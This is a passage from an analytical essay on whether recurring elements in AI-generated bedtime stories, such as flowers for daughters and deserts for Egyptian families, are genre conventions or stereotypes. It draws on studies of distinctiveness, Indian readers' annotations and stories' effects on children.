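Two collections with the same average gap can also offer families very different choices. Lewis and colleagues found that the vocabulary of children's books ranges from strongly masculine to strongly feminine, and that books vary in how closely it matches the gender of their characters, so a parent can look for a book that departs from the usual pattern. Huang and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's portrayals varied less than people's on every quality they measured. If current models' bedtime stories also vary less, a family that relies on one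 model would come across fewer exceptions than it would in a library, even if both portrayed girls the same way on average.

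## Deciding whether a pattern is a convention or a stereotype

Someone who sees no problem in the flowers and dragons of generated bedtime stories can argue that they simply belong to the genre:

1. A genre consists of elements that recur from story to story.
2. Anyone who asks for a bedtime story asks for those elements.
3. The words that recur in a model's bedtime stories are therefore what the parent requested.

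Folklore gives this argument some support. Rettberg and Wigers describe how Vladimir Propp broke Russian folk tales down into a fixed set of events in 1928. In one of his examples, a tsar's three daughters stay too long in the garden and a dragon kidnaps them. Three heroes fight the dragon, rescue the daughters and receive a reward. The tale links the garden with the daughters and the dragon with the heroes, much as the word lists of Rooein and colleagues do. Models also respond when a prompt names a genre. In the short stories that Brei and colleagues generated, domestic fiction had hardly any stylised protagonists (exaggerated rather than lifelike), while science fiction and fantasy had the most.

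Muthukumarana and colleagues used matched prompts that changed only the child's gender. Because the genre was the same in both sets, it can explain what the stories for daughters and sons have in common, but it can't explain how they differ.

A defender of the convention can answer that the genre isn't constant, because "daughter" prompts a subgenre such as the princess tale. GPT-4o's stories fit this idea, since "princess" was the word most strongly associated with daughters, apart from names. Sons may get their own subgenre, such as adventure stories with a villain. That would fit Muthukumarana and colleagues' finding that words for immoral behaviour were 19% more frequent in stories for sons, while words for moral behaviour were only 1.7% more frequent, although nobody has checked the plots.

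An invented example shows how much a subgenre could explain. Suppose a model writes princess tales for 30% of daughters and 5% of sons. Flowers appear in 60% of its princess tales and 20% of its other stories, whoever the child is. Then 32% of the stories for daughters contain flowers, compared with 22% of those for sons. The whole gap comes from the choice of tale:

(0.30 − 0.05) × (0.60 − 0.20) = 0.10

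The parent, however, asked only for a bedtime story. The princess-tale subgenre explains the flowers, but the choice of subgenre depends on the child's gender. A model that chooses a princess tale because the child is a girl has associated girls with princesses, and the comparison measures that association.

The defender is right that a single choice of subgenre can produce dozens of marker words, so a list of 20 words isn't evidence of 20 separate biases. A developer who wanted to remove the difference would have to change which kinds of tale the model writes, since deleting mentions of flowers would achieve little. The defender is also right that words equally common for daughters and sons need no explanation beyond the genre. But the critic is right that an unrequested choice based on the child's gender needs a justification other than genre.

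A pattern can also be both a convention and a stereotype. In Propp's example, the convention is that young women wait for rescue. Centuries of use have made this plot familiar, but it still generalises about women.

The argument from genre is stronger for nationality than for gender. "My daughter" is the normal way to say who the story is for, but a parent who writes "I am an Egyptian father" has added a detail he didn't need to give, and he may expect it to matter. He still hasn't said whether he wants a desert, a block of flats in Cairo or no sign of Egypt.

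The argument that users requested the default fails when they ask for something else and still get it. *Fabula* (Mirowski, Wedin and colleagues, 2026) describes how 25 writers tried a Google DeepMind app for planning and writing scripts, which ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash at the time. One writer found the female characters "timid, quiet, shy". Another wanted an evil mother and couldn't get one, and a third kept asking for a sassy older Central Asian woman but got a bland one. These are individual complaints about scripts, and the paper doesn't count how often the app followed such instructions, but they show that a default can persist against the user's wishes.

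### Distinctive or typical

Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues (2016), in *Stereotypes*, distinguish between a group's typical traits, which are the most common in the group, and its distinctive traits, which are much more common there than in a comparison group. Only about 17% of Florida's residents are elderly, and the largest age bracket is 19 to 44. But people picture Floridians as old because Florida differs most from the rest of the United States in its share of people over 65. They picture the Irish with red hair for the same reason, although only about 10% of Irish people have it.

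Bordalo and colleagues measure distinctiveness with a ratio. If p(t) is the share of the group with trait t, and q(t) is the share of the comparison group, then:

R(t) = p(t) / q(t)

When people think about the group, traits with a high ratio come to mind first and take up too much of the picture. In one version of the model, the share that people imagine is:

s(t) = p(t) × R(t)^θ / Σ p(u) × R(u)^θ

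The sum is over all possible traits u. If θ is 0, people imagine the true shares. The higher θ is, the more they exaggerate. The next table applies the formula to an invented country with some desert.

| Where children live | This country | Elsewhere | R | Imagined share, θ = 1 | Imagined share, θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desert | 5% | 0.5% | 10 | 34% | 83% |
| City | 45% | 60% | 0.75 | 23% | 4% |
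| Farmland | 50% | 39.5% | 1.27 | 43% | 13% |

When the exaggeration is strong, a setting that one child in 20 knows makes up most of what people picture. Bordalo and colleagues call the real difference behind such a belief its "kernel of truth". A stereotype can therefore grow out of an accurate observation, so pointing out that Egypt has deserts does not defend the Egyptian stories. A stereotype also need not be hostile or even wrong. When two groups differ greatly, the trait that distinguishes one group is often also typical of it, as with blond hair in Sweden.

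"Desert" is typical of Egypt if the researcher counts land area, but not if they count the places where Egyptians grow up. It distinguishes Egypt from Germany but hardly from Sudan. In laboratory experiments, Bordalo and colleagues kept a group of everyday objects the same and changed only the group it was compared with. People's estimates for the unchanged group moved towards whatever had become distinctive of it. In survey data, Americans also exaggerated the real differences between Democrats and Republicans, most of all on issues where the parties had highly distinctive positions.

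This account is about human memory, and nobody has shown that language models exaggerate in the same way. A model could portray Egypt similarly because its training text mentions the country's deserts more often than its suburbs.

The usual scores for marker words are based on the same ratio of rates, R, so they pick out distinctive words by design. In the invented country, an accurate set of stories would place 5% of its children in the desert, and "desert" could still top the list of marker words. Such a list will therefore tend to look like a list of stereotypes even if the stories are fair. The percentage of children placed in each setting shows whether the distinctive setting has also become the usual one.

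### Five tests

A researcher can examine a pattern with five tests, in this order:

1. Swap the group and keep the genre.
2. Check the facts of the place.
3. Compare the pattern with the range of human stories.
4. See whether one image crowds out the alternatives.
5. Ask the people portrayed.

The swap comes first because if the groups don't differ, there is nothing more to explain. For the princess tale, the researcher should run the swap both with an open request and with the subgenre fixed, as in "a princess tale for my son".

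Researchers also need to repeat the swap for each setting they study. Muthukumarana and colleagues found that words of agency were about 16% more frequent for sons when the family came from Iran, but less than half a percent more frequent when it came from the Philippines. They didn't test whether the countries really differ, and some models reversed the pattern for particular countries. Short multiple-choice tests of bias can't replace tests on real stories. Research that Muthukumarana and colleagues cite found no significant correlation between the standard scores from such tests and scores on longer tasks, including bedtime stories.

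Checking facts works best for specific claims. In *TALES*, the study of stories set in India, one reader objected to a description of Latur as agriculturally prosperous because the district is prone to drought. Another asked whether a story about Kathmandu, in Nepal, was set in the Middle Ages, since its characters bartered apples for grain. Factual objections can also be disputable. One reader rejected a camel ride into "the desert beyond Jodhpur's edge" on the grounds that there is no desert there, although Jodhpur is nicknamed the gateway to the Thar Desert.

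Facts are less help in deciding about gender. Even if surveys showed that girls like flowers more than boys do on average, they wouldn't show whether the daughter in the prompt likes them. A true average makes the stereotype more accurate, but applying it to her when the prompt gives no other details about her is still stereotyping.

The comparison with human stories needs a range, because a single average doesn't show how much authors differ. Suppose that some collections by Egyptian authors use desert settings in 10% of their stories and others in 40% (the figures are invented, since nobody has counted). A model that uses them in 35% of its stories is then within the convention, and a model at 60% is beyond it. Local authors may also write with outsiders in mind. Rettberg and Wigers mention the "extroverted African novel", a term for books by African authors who write more for an international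 audience than for other Africans. An expert interviewed by Mirowski and colleagues uses "Arabian Nights" to explain the dastan, a Persian and South Asian tradition of long heroic tales, because it is the closest reference that English-speaking Western audiences have. A baseline of famous books in English could therefore reflect the version made for outsiders rather than the tradition itself.

An accurate and traditional image can still become a problem if it is the only one that appears. Rettberg and Wigers found that after about ten stories for a country, the same kinds of content kept recurring. They add that a model trained mostly on American text may connect a fjord with the film *Frozen* and cruise ships, while one trained on a local newspaper would more likely connect it with ferries, factories and fishing. Both are accurate, but a child who lives by a fjord would recognise only the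 second as home. Bhatt and colleagues warn that even inoffensive stereotypes can spread a uniform picture of a community, including among its own members.

Crowding out is easy to measure. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of the different settings, the effective number of settings is:

N = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + …)

The measure is 5 for five equally common settings and 1 for a single setting. If "no landscape" counts as a setting, the labels in the data of Rooein and colleagues give 4.5 for Iran, 2.2 for Egypt, 1.7 for the label "Middle-Eastern", 1.5 for Germany and 1.0 for Tajikistan. By this measure, settings vary less for German families than for Egyptian ones, partly because "greenery" covers forests, hills and meadows, whereas "desert" is a much narrower label. Even so, the result is a reason to look for crowding out in stories about Western countries as well.

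### What readers in India found

*TALES* is the most thorough attempt so far to ask the people portrayed what the stories get wrong. The researchers began with 24 participants at an Indian academic institution, who read GPT-4 stories about their own cities and traditions and marked anything that seemed wrong. The researchers sorted these comments into seven categories of misrepresentation, then recruited 108 annotators from 71 cities, towns and villages. Each annotator read five stories written for the place they knew best, some in English and some in their own language. Six models wrote the 540 stories, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025.

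Annotators found at least one misrepresentation in 88% of the stories, and an average of 5.4 per story. Misrepresentations were more common in depictions of small towns and villages than of large cities, and far more common in languages with little training text.

Two of the categories deal directly with the difference between distinctive and typical details. "Clichés" covers stereotypes, exaggeration and romanticised images, which the researchers note aren't necessarily inaccurate. One story had freshly made filter coffee in "every South Indian household". The participant who read it said that people there do drink coffee, but not always filter coffee, and that many prefer tea. Another story combined several famous Punjabi dishes that people rarely eat in one meal. One participant summed up the effect by saying, "I would say the writer is not from India."

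"Oversimplification" is the opposite fault, where a general term replaces a local one. A story about a wedding in Kolkata called the floor decorations "rangoli", a word used across India, instead of the Bengali "alpana". A count of marker words for India might well include "rangoli" as a sign of local colour, but a reader from Kolkata would see it as a mistake.

The 88% figure includes spelling mistakes and gaps in logic as well as stereotypes, so it isn't the share of stories with stereotypes. Language errors were the most common kind in the non-English stories. Each story had only one annotator, so there is no way to tell how often two people from the same town would agree. The annotators were also looking for faults, and they didn't read any stories by Indian authors for comparison, where a careful reader might find clichés too.

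Misrepresentation also explains only part of how readers felt about the stories. Readers gave them an average of 3.25 out of 5 for relatability, and the correlation between this rating and the number of misrepresentations was only −0.27. A story can avoid mistakes by leaving out local details. Llama 3.3 70B had the fewest misrepresentations per story, at 3.5, but also the fewest references to local food, places and customs, at about 46. Gemini 2.5 Pro included about 87 and misrepresented a smaller share of them, and its stories received the highest ratings, so deleting marker words is a poor remedy for stereotypes.

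The researchers also tested whether the models lacked the knowledge they needed. They turned the annotators' comments into 1,683 questions, such as where a particular statue stands, and people checked each one. On average, the models correctly answered 77% of the English questions and 60% of those in Indian languages. GPT-4.1 correctly answered 76% of the English questions that came from its own mistakes. Guessing helped a little, since 245 of the 568 English questions were multiple-choice or true-or-false. A question also draws attention to the detail that the story got wrong. Even so, the models often had the right information and didn't use it. A parent might get a better story by asking the model to check local details first, although *TALES* didn't test this.

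### Six cases

The next table applies the tests to six patterns, using Rooein and colleagues' figures for the model-written stories. It has no column for asking the people portrayed, because nobody has asked them about any of these patterns.

| Pattern | Swap the group | Facts of the place | Human range | Crowding out | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers for girls | Small difference | Can't settle it for one child | Similar associations, but no figure for flowers | No sign of it | Stereotype, but its importance is disputed |
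| Desert for Egypt | Large difference | True of most land, not of most homes | Not measured | Partly | Disputed |
| Desert for "Middle-Eastern" | Large difference | Untrue of most homes | Not measured | Yes | Stereotype |
| Carpets for Middle Eastern families | Clear difference | A real craft, unless they fly | Flying carpets are a stock motif | Not measured | Disputed |
| Dragons for Chinese families | No figure for China | Depends on the kind of dragon | Long tradition | Not measured | Probably convention |
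| Forests for German families | Greenery common elsewhere too | True of about a third of the land | Stock setting of fairy tales | Yes | Convention, but a narrow one |

The association with flowers fits the definition of a stereotype, but it is weak, and a parent could reasonably find it harmless. A stronger objection would need evidence that flowers replace other elements, such as dragons or journeys.

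The two desert cases differ because of their labels. A parent who names Egypt has at least picked a mostly desert country, but "Middle-Eastern" also covers Istanbul, Beirut and the mountains of Iran. The case for convention is weakest for "Middle-Eastern", because the label doesn't refer to any one storytelling tradition set mainly in deserts.

It is hard to judge from a word count whether the carpets in a story are a stereotype. A carpet on the floor of a house in Isfahan is an ordinary object, a flying carpet is a fairy-tale convention, and a carpet seller in every market is a stereotype. It is also unclear whose convention the flying carpet is, since European translators did much to shape the *Arabian Nights* that most Western readers know.

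The dragon example is partly hypothetical because there is no separate figure for Chinese families. Dragons have a long history in Chinese stories, usually as powerful and often benevolent beings who control water and rain. A dragon like that would follow a Chinese convention, while one that guards gold and kidnaps princesses would follow a European convention even in a Chinese setting.

The German forests show that the tests can conflict. They have a basis in geography and in the tales of the Brothers Grimm, yet green settings dominate the German stories even more than deserts dominate the Egyptian ones. Anyone who objects to the deserts only because they are so frequent has to object to the forests as well. One could reply that readers outside Germany have plenty of other images of the country, such as cars, football and Berlin, while many of them know little about Egypt beyond pyramids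 and sand. This reply depends on how stories affect the people who hear them.

### Effects on child readers

*Exposure to stereotype-relevant stories shapes children’s implicit gender stereotypes* (Block, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) describes the most relevant experiment, which tested 336 children aged six to eleven at a science centre in North America. An assistant read each child two short stories about a boy and a girl growing up. In the stereotyped version, the boys loved maths and took jobs such as maths professor, while the girls loved reading and became writers. A second version reversed the roles, and a third was about swimming and tennis. The children then took a version of the Implicit Association Test.

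Children who had heard the stereotyped stories linked maths with boys more strongly than those who had heard about sport. The link was weaker among children who had heard the reversed stories than among those who had heard the stereotyped ones, and it was not distinguishable from zero. The stories had no significant effect on how strongly the children linked maths with themselves.

This is good evidence that a few minutes of stereotyped fiction can affect children's associations, at least briefly. The comparison between the stereotyped and reversed stories is the most reliable, because the researchers assigned children to those two groups at random but recruited the sport group later. The children took the test straight after the stories, so the results don't show how long the effect lasts. The stories were also much blunter than anything in the word counts, because they stated outright who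 was good at maths, whereas a model might only mention a garden somewhat more often for daughters.

Most other research has tested whether books can weaken stereotypes rather than whether they create them. *Do storybooks really break children's gender stereotypes?* (Abad and Pruden, 2013) reviews this work and describes several encouraging results. Young children who heard about a child of their own sex with an untypical toy, such as a girl with a dump truck, immediately played more with such toys. First graders who used a gender-fair reading book for a school year considered more activities suitable for both sexes. In Zimbabwe, over 73% of girls who spent a year reading about women in untypical careers switched to less traditional career plans, although they still believed that some household tasks were only for men or only for women.

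Other results were less encouraging. In one experiment, the effect was gone after a week. Some children misremembered untypical characters as fitting the stereotype, even after the researchers corrected them. In many studies, girls' views changed but boys' did not. As of 2013, Abad and Pruden knew of no study that had tested for long-lasting change.

There is even less evidence on regional stereotypes. Block and colleagues cite two studies in which short stories about admirable Black characters reduced children's implicit racial bias for up to an hour. One found this effect only in children aged nine to twelve, who are past the usual age for bedtime stories. Both studies concerned race in North America, and it is unclear whether they are relevant to what a German child learns about Egypt from a story about a desert.

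None of these experiments used stories by language models, or stories that differed only in how often certain words appeared. Rooein and colleagues and Muthukumarana and colleagues acknowledge that they have no evidence of effects on children. A suitable trial would give families a new generated story every night for several months. Half would get a model's usual stories, and half would get stories with the difference between daughters and sons removed. Researchers would test the children's beliefs when the trial ends and again some months later.

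Some objections don't depend on the outcome of such a trial. Muthukumarana and colleagues argue that, if a parent hasn't mentioned the child's interests, changing the child's gender should not systematically restrict the abilities, activities and roles in the stories. This principle concerns fair treatment, and it allows stories to vary and to reflect personal details the parent supplies. A parent who accepts it can object to a model that gives daughters fewer adventures, even if the stories never change what those daughters believe about girls.
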